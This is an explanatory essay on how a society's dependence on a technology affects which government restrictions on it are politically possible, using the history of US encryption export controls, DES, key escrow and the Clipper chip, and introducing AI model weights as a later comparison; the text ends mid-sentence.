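# How dependence on a technology changes which restrictions are politically possible: encryption and AI model weights

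## The claim, its terms and the explanations that compete with it

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States licensed its export under the same rules as weapons. It now protects card payments, medical records and private messages. AI model weights are a newer technology. They are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they make up a working AI model when combined with the software to run them. Governments have tried to restrict the spread of both technologies, and a recurring claim in the arguments over each is that a government can restrict a technology while few people use it but loses that ability once commerce depends on it.

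In its strong form, the claim is that restricting a technology becomes politically impossible once it is infrastructure, meaning that so many other activities rely on it that removing or weakening it harms people who never directly chose it. In its weak form, the claim is only that restriction becomes harder, so lawmakers take longer, exempt the heaviest users and settle for less than they first wanted.

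A single restriction that a government imposed and kept after a technology had spread would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to refute because almost anything short of a quick and sweeping ban is compatible with it. Testing it requires comparing similar rules at different levels of dependence. Dependence here means the total money and time that all users would need to replace the technology. By that measure, dependence is greater when a thousand banks would each need three years to switch than when a million people could each switch in an afternoon.

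### Keys, messages and models

Most everyday encryption combines two methods. In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver use the same secret key. This is fast, but they first have to agree on a key without an eavesdropper learning it. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Public-key methods are slow, so a browser or messaging app typically uses them to agree on a new symmetric key, then uses that key to encrypt the content.

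A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can try every possible key. Each added bit doubles the number of keys to try, because it can be either 0 or 1, so a symmetric key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. Three lengths recur in the history of encryption policy.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at a billion keys per second | Full search at a trillion keys per second |
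|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years | about 10¹⁹ years |

On average, the attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. Lengthening the key from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the attacker's work by 65,536. Lengthening it again to 128 bits multiplies the work by a further 4.7 × 10²¹, while the user hardly notices a difference in speed.

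Key length was thus a convenient basis for an export control, a rule requiring a government licence before a product, software or technical information goes to a foreign country or person. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a study of encryption policy by an arm of the US national academies, describes how mass-market software with 40-bit keys qualified for the lighter of two American licensing regimes. The same rules allowed public keys of up to 512 bits. Attackers on public-key systems exploit mathematical structure instead of trying every key, so public keys have to be much longer and the two limits are not comparable.

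With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating users hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them, even under a court order. This conflicts with lawful access, the ability of police or intelligence agencies to read communications or stored data when they have legal authority. One proposed solution is key escrow, in which someone holds a copy of the key, or the means to rebuild it, for government use. Later versions were called key recovery.

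For AI, the main technical distinction is how a developer distributes a model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers and customers use it over the internet, so a government can order the provider to withdraw access. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so after its release the developer cannot withdraw the copies on other people's machines.

### Why control might get harder with time

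David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, he argued, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 changing the car's design and use would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harms, but so many other technologies had been built around the car that changing it meant changing them too.

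The weak form of the claim is that late control is "costly and slow". In the same sentence, Collingridge also wrote that control is "not rarely impossible", but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, replace those words with an ellipsis when they quote him. He did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling point out that much of his work concerns remedies: keeping several options open, and preferring technologies with low fixed costs and short lead times, so that mistakes are cheap to find and undo. Croy objects that nobody can price this flexibility early on, for the same reason that nobody can foresee a technology's harms. He also doubts that a new technology's consequences are always so hard to foresee. Collingridge gives no test for when a technology counts as new, and Croy offers the electric car of 1990 as a hard case, arguing that its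 consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. If he is right, governments can sometimes know enough to act before a technology spreads.

One explanation for why a technology becomes harder to control later is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes constituencies that form around a technology and obstruct control because they want the technology to continue. The economist W. Brian Arthur offered another explanation, which does not depend on lobbying. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and small inducements to individual drivers will not get them to switch.

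His formal model works as follows. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some start with a preference for A and others for B, and each technology pays more the more people already have it. Take an adopter who would get 10 units more from B than from A if nobody had either, and let each earlier adopter add half a unit. This person picks B until A is 20 adopters ahead. Beyond that point even those who prefer B choose A, and A's lead can only grow. In general the switch comes when

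A's lead > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

where *a* and *b* are the starting values of the two technologies to someone who prefers B, and *s* is the gain from each earlier adopter. The same numbers give the price of a reversal. When A leads by 100, a subsidy of 40 units will bring the next such adopter back to B; when it leads by 1,000, the subsidy has to be 490. So the price climbs with every adoption but is finite at each point, which favours the weak form. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, is correspondingly careful, and calls the outcome "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies". Nor does his model include an owner who can set prices or refuse customers. It therefore fits a published encryption method, or published weights, better than a hosted model.

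Arthur calls benefits that rise with adoption "increasing returns." In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson used the idea to define path dependence as a process in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely and changing course harder. He adopted Arthur's four sources of increasing returns: high set-up costs, users who get better with practice, value that depends on others using the technology, and people's tendency to back whatever they expect to win.

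Pierson argues that politics makes changing course harder still. Lawmakers deliberately make laws hard to overturn because they expect their rivals to hold office one day. Politicians also focus on the short term, and the drawbacks of a switch appear immediately while the benefits arrive after someone else has taken office. Pierson quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

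Even so, Pierson does not accept the strong form of the claim. He writes that options "may be foreclosed" after a long run of positive feedback, but denies that anything is locked in permanently. Governments can sometimes force everyone to switch at the same time, as Britain did when it moved to the metric system. He calls that a modest case, because switching costs were low and the main problem was coordination, and he doubts that governments will often succeed when switching costs are high.

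His argument also helps advocates of early restriction, because a restriction is itself a policy and has the same inertia as any other. An export control adopted when few people care can outlast the conditions that made it easy to adopt. The concept of path dependence is easy to overuse, and Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that it has come to cover almost any process in which someone finds increasing returns.

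Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, described a similar resistance as momentum. He argued that a mature technical system includes companies, government agencies, professional societies and engineering schools as well as machines, and that these institutions all push it along its existing course. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, contestation, and decline*, summarise his view that only something on the scale of a war breaks such momentum. Drawing on other historians, they add that social and regulatory movements can also break it when technical change helps them. They also argue that Hughes's account ends too early, because mature systems get rearranged, fought over and sometimes lost, as with American electric streetcars and British coal.

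John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the most influential account of when governments act. It describes three streams that run more or less separately: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and the political mood, including who has just won an election. When the three meet, a policy window opens, and advocates with a proposal ready can push it through before attention moves on. For restrictions, a policy window is a period when a government can adopt one that it could not have adopted before or after. Kingdon's windows reopen with the next disaster or election, whereas the claim about infrastructure requires a window that closes for good, or at least opens less wide each time.

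Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) provides the usual explanation of why a few concentrated losers beat a scattered majority. Suppose a restriction would cost five companies 100 million dollars each and benefit 300 million people by two dollars each. The public would gain more than the companies lose, but no citizen will spend a day lobbying for two dollars, and each can hope that others will do it. The companies have every reason to hire lawyers. This explanation only partly fits the claim. As a technology becomes infrastructure, more people would lose from its restriction, but many of them would lose only a little, so on Olson's reasoning they should be bad at organising. Dependence produces effective opposition mainly where a limited number of large firms, such as banks or software vendors, depend on the technology and have enough at stake to act alone.

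### Why dependence can invite regulation instead

Telephones, banks and electricity became infrastructure and ended up among the most heavily regulated industries. In the United States, Congress placed telephone companies under federal regulation in 1910 and created the Federal Communications Commission to oversee them in 1934. After the bank failures of the early 1930s, Congress set up federal deposit insurance and barred deposit-taking banks from most securities business. In 1970 it required banks to keep records for investigators and report large cash transactions, in large part because almost everyone by then used a bank or knew someone who did.

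Dependence should work in this direction for several reasons. A breakdown in something few people use is rarely a political problem, but a wave of bank failures quickly becomes one. Users may also want the rules, because the high switching costs that protect a technology from removal also give its owner power over them. Someone who cannot leave a telephone monopoly, for example, would like a regulator to limit its prices. Enforcement can also become easier as a technology matures. Where fixed costs are high, an industry often shrinks to a few large operators, which gives the government a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain where a few actors can make a rule effective. Hughes himself counted government agencies among the parts of a system that give it momentum.

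Electricity supply in London shows how much such rules can shape a technology. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compares early twentieth-century London with Chicago, where one company's network ran on a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, and its electricity was expensive. British engineers and their science were as good as anyone's. Hughes traces the difference to a series of Acts of Parliament, beginning in 1882, that confined electrical systems within local government boundaries so that local governments could regulate or buy them. According to the introduction to his American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, such episodes convinced Hughes that technology is "quite tamable".

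Parliament began legislating on electricity in 1882, when public supply had barely started, so London is also a case of early rules shaping an industry for decades. It therefore supports the claim about timing and the opposite mechanism about equally well. Telephones and banks are clearer examples of rules introduced when people were already using the service.

The two mechanisms conflict less if we distinguish rules by how they affect the thing people depend on. Deposit insurance makes a bank account more useful. A cap on key length weakens the protection that encryption exists to provide, for honest users as well as everyone else. The reporting rules of 1970 fall somewhere in between. They reduced financial privacy but left payments working, and they lasted. This suggests a narrower version of the claim, that dependence protects the function users rely on but leaves governments fairly free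 to impose duties on whoever provides it.

American encryption rules in the mid-1990s fit that version. The National Research Council lists an exemption for products intended only for banking or money transactions, which could use encryption of any strength while ordinary mass-market software was limited to 40 bits. The restriction survived by exempting a sector that could not do without strong encryption. But banks already kept records and answered to regulators, so the government may have let them encrypt because it gave up very little by doing so.

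### Adopting a rule and making it work

A restriction's political viability is easy to confuse with its enforceability. A restriction is politically viable if a government can adopt it and keep it in force, given who gains, who loses and how well each side is organised. It is enforceable if, once in force, it can stop the conduct it targets.

American export licences for strong encryption in the 1990s show that a restriction can be secure in law but hard to enforce. The exporter had to write limits on use and resale into its contract with the foreign buyer. If the buyer ignored them, the US government could seize any American assets the buyer had, refuse it further exports, or ask its home government for help. The National Research Council judged these methods "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow", but added that officials did use them. How much this mattered depends on the goal, because poorly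 enforced controls can still delay the spread of a technology. The council's committee concluded that delay was the purpose of the encryption controls, and that senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept communications would decline in the long run.

### Other reasons a restriction fails

When a government abandons a restriction on a widely used technology, dependence is the obvious suspect. There are at least four others.

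Foreign availability is the degree to which buyers can get an equivalent product from a country that does not restrict it. When it is high, a restriction shifts sales to foreign firms and stops very little, and this can be true even when the technology has few users. For ordinary goods with both civilian and military uses, American law in the 1990s required officials to consider whether buyers could get a substantially equivalent product abroad. Officials could ignore the question for items on the munitions list, which included most strong encryption.

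Court rulings work differently again. Even in a case brought by a single plaintiff, a judge may strike down a rule for violating free speech or exceeding an agency's powers, without asking how many businesses it would hurt.

Some proposals fail because they are badly designed, as critics said of the Clipper chip, the US government's key-escrow device of 1993. The test of this explanation is whether a repaired version would have succeeded. If no repair is possible, because any access for the police would also weaken the system's protection against criminals, the technical flaw is hard to separate from users' dependence, because the flaw matters so much when so many people would be exposed to it.

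Finally, restrictions may have failed because no attack or scandal made the harm vivid. If so, a serious enough one would have made them politically possible, however much people depended on the technology.

These explanations tend to arrive together. A technology that spreads acquires foreign makers, customers who can afford to sue, and engineers with a reason to pick apart government proposals, so dependence may do some of its work through its rivals. The number of episodes is also small. Pierson admits the same difficulty for path dependence in general, where a researcher has many variables, few cases and a sequence of events to explain in each. No formula will sort this out, but five questions about each episode make it possible to compare one with another:

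1. Who depended on the technology, and what would replacing it have cost them?
2. What substitute existed, at home or abroad?
3. Where was the chokepoint, and could the government reach it?
4. What shock, if any, prompted officials to act?
5. Did the government adopt the restriction, narrow it or drop it, and did a court or a technical flaw force its hand?

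## Cryptography as a military technology, 1945 to 1992

For about three decades after the Second World War, the people who depended on encryption were soldiers, diplomats and spies. A few private firms built cipher machines, but they too sold mainly to governments (Diffie and Landau, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, 2000). Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography and fought the government over it, so he is a participant as well as a historian. The United States put all cryptography, whatever its purpose, on its Munitions List, the register of goods it licenses as weapons.

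### How the licences worked

Congress gave the executive broad peacetime power over exports in the Export Control Act of 1949. It also largely exempted export rules from public comment and judicial review, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The State Department regulated munitions exports under separate, stricter rules. It controlled most encryption exports this way until 1996, when the Commerce Department took them over.

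A company that wanted to sell a cipher machine abroad applied to the State Department for a licence, naming the product and the actual customer. The State Department then consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Altman and McGlone write in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that the department relied "almost entirely" on the NSA to decide which products needed a licence and what the licensing policy should be. The NSA was therefore vetting products that would make foreign messages harder for it to read. The department had no deadline for deciding, and an exporter could not challenge a refusal in court. Until 1983, every export of cryptography needed its own licence.

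Diffie and Landau describe why this approval process suited governments better than businesses. It took weeks or months, often longer than a company allowed for buying a whole computer system. Manufacturers who sold through dealers might not know who the final customer was. Neither problem mattered much while the buyers were foreign ministries.

The controls covered information about cryptography, called "technical data", as well as finished products. The NSA kept the most advanced methods classified. But no law stopped Americans from selling or using encryption within the United States.

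### The Data Encryption Standard

The first important civilian customer for cryptography was Lloyds Bank in London, which asked IBM in 1971 how to secure transactions from a cash dispenser. IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already designed a cipher called Lucifer, but the company had no immediate use for it. This account comes from *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a history that the NSA commissioned for its own staff and later declassified.

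At the same time, the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, was looking for a single cipher to protect unclassified government data. It asked industry for designs in 1973 and again in 1974, and chose a modified Lucifer. The NSA was divided over whether to help. A good public cipher could spread to foreign governments and drug traffickers. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting a lot of information from the telephone calls of American officials and defence companies, which was a reason to improve protection at home.

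Once the NSA had decided to help, it tried to limit the damage. According to Johnson, it worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, and pressed for a key short enough that someone with a great deal of money could still try them all. IBM had used a 128-bit key in an earlier design and a 64-bit key in this one. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 256 times as much work as trying every 48-bit key, and 1/256 as much as trying every 64-bit key.

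Before the Data Encryption Standard (DES) became official in July 1977, the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on how long it would take to try every possible key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reports the estimates. Bureau officials said it would take 17,000 years on their existing machines, or roughly 134,000 keys a second. Most participants thought that $10 to $12 million would buy a special machine that could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day, at about 830 billion keys a second. If any of the shorter estimates was right, the most likely attacker was a government.

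The committee's staff found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists they consulted thought the standard would be safe for at least five to ten years. When a journalist later asked the NSA whether it had ever imposed or attempted to impose a weakness on DES, the agency cited the Senate investigation in a reply archived by the PRIVACY Forum. Johnson's account of the push for 48 bits suggests that this answer was incomplete. There is less support for the suspicion of a hidden flaw, since some of the changes the NSA suggested seem to have protected DES against a method of attack that few outsiders then knew about. The agency also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds.

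DES is good evidence that timing matters. The NSA had no power to dictate a key length to American banks, but it could influence the choice in the mid-1970s because hardly anybody had bought encryption equipment yet. The 56-bit key was still the federal standard two decades later, when outside researchers broke it by brute force.

### The attempt to control research

In November 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced RSA, a practical method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Johnson writes that people in the secret cryptologic world had found the same method about five years earlier and still considered it secret. The National Science Foundation had helped pay for the MIT work. The NSA had reviewed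 Rivest's grant application, but it was worded so generally that the reviewers missed the threat and returned it without comment.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. Giving only his home address, he warned that the papers might break the arms export rules. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own, though Johnson adds that Meyer had been promoting the idea inside the agency. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) says that professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally.

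Secrecy orders had more force. A 1951 law let the Patent Office forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978, six months after his university applied for a patent on an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reasons and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order that October.

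Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in the same month as Meyer's letter, first sought a new law. His staff drafted a bill to create a board that could block the publication of sensitive cryptographic work for up to five years. Violations would carry prison sentences of five years. The bill, in Johnson's words, was "basically dead on arrival". Congress had just investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies, and President Carter's staff wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls. The existing rules were also legally weak. A Justice Department memo, printed with the record of House hearings in 1980, found the arms export rules unconstitutional, according to the index of *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive*, kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

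So Inman negotiated. At his request the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and administrators, along with the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It recommended a voluntary trial instead:

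- Authors would send the NSA a manuscript at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
- The NSA would return it promptly, explaining any changes, cuts or delays it wanted as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Neither authors nor publishers had to take part, or to comply with what the NSA asked.

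Davida was the only member to vote against it. He feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and he doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems. Hellman, one of the NSA's sharpest critics over DES, voted in favour.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, settling both cases with the authors. The scheme was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council found that the agency had asked for few changes, and saw no lasting harm to research. But the NSA could not have gotten stricter review. Wallerstein reports that it worried about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through, since a journal could be reviewing the manuscript at the same time. He also doubts that the model would transfer easily to other fields, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another, and produced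 fewer than 100 papers a year.

Officials had more leverage over research that the government funded. Adleman's 1980 grant from the National Science Foundation required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to similar terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

### Banks, passwords and mass-market software

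Diffie and Landau argue that the government soon realised it could control the sale of products even if it could not control research. The NSA and the State Department then relaxed the export rules in stages, mostly for customers and functions that posed little threat to American intelligence gathering.

Banks got the most generous terms. An exception for banking products let cash machines, shop payment terminals and equipment for encrypting transfers between banks use keys of any length. Altman and McGlone note, however, that officials asked questions when a simple device contained unusually strong encryption. Banks could also usually get licences for strong encryption of their other internal messages, as could foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

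According to the National Research Council, banks got the first exception because security officials accepted that the world's financial system deserved strong protection, and because banks were then the main civilian customers for encryption. Both reasons fit the idea that governments loosen restrictions on a technology when people depend on it. The exception was also easy to limit to banking, because a cash machine that encrypts payments cannot easily be used to encrypt diplomatic cables.

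The government gave up even less by loosening controls on authentication products, which prove who sent a message or that nobody has altered it. In one common method, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. The message can stay unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can still read it. The government began moving these products to the Commerce Department's lighter controls case by case in 1987 and moved the rest in 1990. In practice, authentication was hard to separate from encryption. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for verifying users on a network, removed all of its cryptographic code because the same code could also hide messages.

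Banks showed their strength most clearly in a dispute over replacing DES. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES, but it then announced that it would stop endorsing such products after 1988 and promote classified hardware designs that were incompatible with them. Banks had invested heavily in DES and asked the government to keep it. In 1987, partly because of this dispute, Congress gave responsibility for civilian standards to the Commerce Department's standards agency, which renewed DES the following year. The banks' dependence on DES thus helped preserve a cipher weakened by a short key, which the NSA had helped to shorten.

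In 1992, after negotiations with the software industry, the government agreed to give quick approval to mass-market programs that used either of two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, RC2 and RC4, with keys of up to 40 bits. The programs could not let users change the cipher or the way keys were handled. To check that a program complied, the State Department sent the vendor a test message and a key, and the vendor sent back the encrypted result. If the result was correct, the product moved to the Commerce Department's list, and the vendor generally needed no separate licence for each foreign customer. The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter instead of the official register of regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

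The National Research Council's committee found no specific analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month, which was too little protection for product plans or personnel files. The limit was also uncomfortable for the NSA, because interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second, and it cannot do that well if a large share of traffic is encrypted, even weakly.

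### Few users or few builders?

Export controls on products survived this period, while the attempt to restrict publication largely failed. Hardly any businesses depended on either in 1977, so low dependence is not enough to make a restriction succeed. One reason for the difference is that products passed through a chokepoint. The State Department could stop a crate of cipher machines from a known manufacturer, but a mathematician needed only a journal and could invoke the First Amendment. The other reason is that export controls were already in place, whereas Inman needed a new law to control publication. No shock helped him get one. The intelligence scandals of the 1970s made new powers for the NSA harder to defend, and the discovery of Soviet eavesdropping was a reason to spread encryption.

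Scarce expertise explains the early years well, because few companies could have designed a cipher and the standards bureau had to ask the NSA to judge the designs it received. It explains the years after 1977 less well, because the published standard gave engineers anywhere a complete and well-tested cipher. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981), in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, cite a count of three dozen makers of cryptographic terminals worldwide, ten of them foreign. The largest foreign maker, the Swiss firm Crypto AG, exported to more than ninety countries. But this foreign supply was less independent than it looked, because the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970 and rigged its machines, as the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020.

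Weak demand better explains the limited use of encryption in the later years. Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength, and in 1981 a DES device cost 1,500 to 3,000 dollars installed, well within a company's budget. Yet even in 1996 the National Research Council found that cryptography was not widely used in the United States or abroad. It suspected that both export controls and a lack of attention to security were to blame, but could not say how much each contributed. The controls did weaken some products sold in the United States, because software companies with large foreign sales preferred to make one exportable version. But this mainly affected encryption built into other software. Americans could still freely buy separate encryption devices, and few outside banking saw a reason to.

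## Key escrow and the telephone wiretap law, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T announced the Model 3600, a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES at the press of a button. The National Research Council describes it as the first encrypted telephone backed by a major corporation's marketing. The government could not ban the device without a new law. If it sold well, police with a wiretap order would record only noise.

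In 1993 and 1994 the government tried two ways of keeping wiretaps useful. The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls but let the government recover the key. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of October 1994 required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap. Few people outside the government bought the chip, while CALEA is still in force. If dependence blocked restrictions, CALEA should have failed and the Clipper chip should have succeeded, because in 1994 practically everyone relied on the telephone network and hardly anyone encrypted calls.

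### How the Clipper chip worked

Clinton administration officials said they had three options, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996): do nothing and let strong encryption spread, promote weak encryption, or promote strong encryption with a spare key for the government. They chose the spare key. In February 1994 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, adopted this approach as a federal standard.

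The chip used Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. That is 24 bits longer than the DES key, so trying every key takes about 17 million times as much work. At a trillion keys a second, it would take 38,000 years. The NSA classified the cipher so that nobody could build it into a product without the government's access feature, as Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid explain in *Key Escrowing Today*. Both were insiders, as Denning had reviewed Skipjack for the government and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.

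Every chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip then sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with the unit key. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" shared by every chip. A chip would not start an encrypted conversation until it had received a valid field from the other end.

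When the government programmed a chip, it split the unit key into two components and gave one to each of two escrow agents, NIST and the Treasury Department. One component was a random string as long as the key, and the other had a 1 wherever the key differed from that string and a 0 wherever it matched. For example, if a four-bit key is 1011 and the random component is 0110, the other component is 1101. Someone with both components can rebuild the key at once, but someone with only 0110 cannot rule out any of the 16 possible keys. Cutting the key in half would have been less secure, because a dishonest official at one agency would have known 40 of the 80 bits, and a machine trying a trillion keys a second could have found the other 40 in about a second.

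A wiretap on a Clipper telephone would have gone like this:

1. The police, with a court order, intercept a call and run it through a special decryption machine that contains the family key. The machine opens the outer layer of the access field and reads the chip's serial number.
2. The police send the serial number to both escrow agents and certify that they have legal authority for the tap. A government attorney has to confirm this.
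3. Officers from each escrow agent bring their component on a disk and load it into the machine.
4. The machine combines the components into the unit key, uses that to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call.
5. The police erase the unit key by the time the court's authorisation runs out and send both agents confirmation.

The designers wanted the finished system to do all this within two hours of the request. One unit key could decrypt both sides of a conversation. It could also decrypt every later call on the same telephone, whoever was at the other end, as the law professor A. Michael Froomkin (1996) points out in *It Came From Planet Clipper*.

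In 1994 Matt Blaze, a scientist at Bell Laboratories, showed that the access feature was unreliable (Markoff, 1994, *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*).

### A standard nobody had to use

Buying Clipper telephones was voluntary, even for federal agencies. Congress had not given the executive branch any power over private encryption, and Froomkin argues that the administration was reluctant to ask for it. The administration tried to use its buying power instead. If federal agencies bought Clipper telephones in bulk, people who wanted secure calls with those agencies would need them too. Large orders would also lower the price, eventually making it hard for products without escrow to compete. In terms of Arthur's model of competing technologies, the government was trying to give its preferred technology an early lead. The market barely existed, so the timing argument implies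 that this was close to the best moment to try.

The government argued that the chip improved privacy and preserved an existing police power. Most calls in 1993 had no protection, and anyone with a pair of clips could listen in at a junction box in an apartment basement. A Clipper telephone would prevent that eavesdropping but still allow court-ordered wiretaps. Denning defended the chip in *Newsday* in February 1994, writing that if opponents got their way, all communications would be immune from lawful interception, and "this would be folly." An MIT course page, *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, reproduces the passage.

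Critics replied that criminals would buy something else. Careful criminals would, but the government was also counting on careless ones to use whatever most shops sold. They would use Clipper only if it became the normal choice, so the plan depended on persuading ordinary buyers, who had the least reason to want it.

Other objections concerned trust. Both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch, and Froomkin notes that the government could change the rules for releasing keys without going to Congress, perhaps without telling the public. The Attorney General's procedures expressly gave people no enforceable rights if an agency mishandled their keys. Owners could not get a copy of their own key, so escrow did not give them a backup. The cipher, Skipjack, was classified, so engineers could not inspect it. The government had let a few outside experts examine it, and they found no shortcut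 for breaking it, but they had limited time and resources.

More than 30 electronics companies, including AT&T and IBM, signed a letter to the president raising privacy and other constitutional concerns, according to Reason's *Hide and Peek*. AT&T still put the Clipper chip in its telephone. The companies also had to consider foreign sales. The government was willing to let most foreign customers have Clipper products, but the National Research Council thought foreign governments were very unlikely to buy telephones with an openly announced American access feature. In Senate testimony from May 1994, archived by Elon University, Senator Patrick Leahy worried about the customers of American computer and telecommunications companies. He also objected that the government would hold the keys "before any wiretap order has been issued".

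Almost every written comment that NIST received opposed the standard. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994, 80% opposed the chip after the interviewer described it, and two-thirds thought telephone privacy mattered more than police wiretaps. TIME published the figures in *Who Should Keep the Keys?*, which Huffman (2008) excerpts in *Quote of the day*. The 80% figure is weak evidence, since many respondents had probably never thought about key escrow before the call. The two-thirds figure is more useful because it concerns wiretapping in general, and Congress passed a wiretapping law seven months later.

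By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its encrypted telephones in four versions, only two of which contained a Clipper chip. The version that relied on Clipper alone went mostly to the US government. AT&T's product literature did not feature the chip, so customers had to know to ask about it. The versions without escrow did not sell in large numbers either, so the low total reflects a small market as well as any public rejection of escrow, which is the usual explanation.

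Escrow did better where the government was the customer. Capstone, a chip related to Clipper but made for computer data, used the same cipher and escrow agents. In 1995 the NSA sought 750,000 plug-in cards containing the chip for a Defense Department message system, which planners expected to have up to two million users by 2005. The department could decide what its own staff used, but to reach everyone else the administration was by then offering easier export licences for software with escrowed keys.

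### What Congress required of telephone companies

American law has allowed court-ordered wiretaps since 1968, but at first it did not require telephone companies to help. When one company refused, a federal appeals court sided with it in 1970, and two months later Congress changed the law to require assistance. The change did not settle whether a company had to design its network so that a tap would work. This seldom mattered while a local monopoly owned the lines, because the police could reach a suspect's calls at a known point and settle any difficulty with one company. Mobile phones, features such as call forwarding, and the break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly made wiretapping much harder.

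The FBI collected 183 cases in which these changes had hindered a wiretap, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) breaks them down by category. The largest group, 54 cases, came from mobile networks that could not handle enough taps at once. In another 33, police could not capture the sound and the digits a suspect dialled at the same time. None of the categories was for encryption. The police could therefore document trouble with networks, whereas the case for Clipper rested mostly on a forecast. The FBI gave Congress the individual cases in confidence, so outsiders could not check them. But the telephone industry's main spokesman, Roy Neel, also told senators that police would probably lose much of their ability to tap some new services.

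Representatives Don Edwards, a Democrat, and Henry Hyde, a Republican, introduced the bill, *H.R. 4922* (1994), on 9 August. It became law on 25 October, eleven weeks later. Under the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), telephone companies had four years to make their networks able to:

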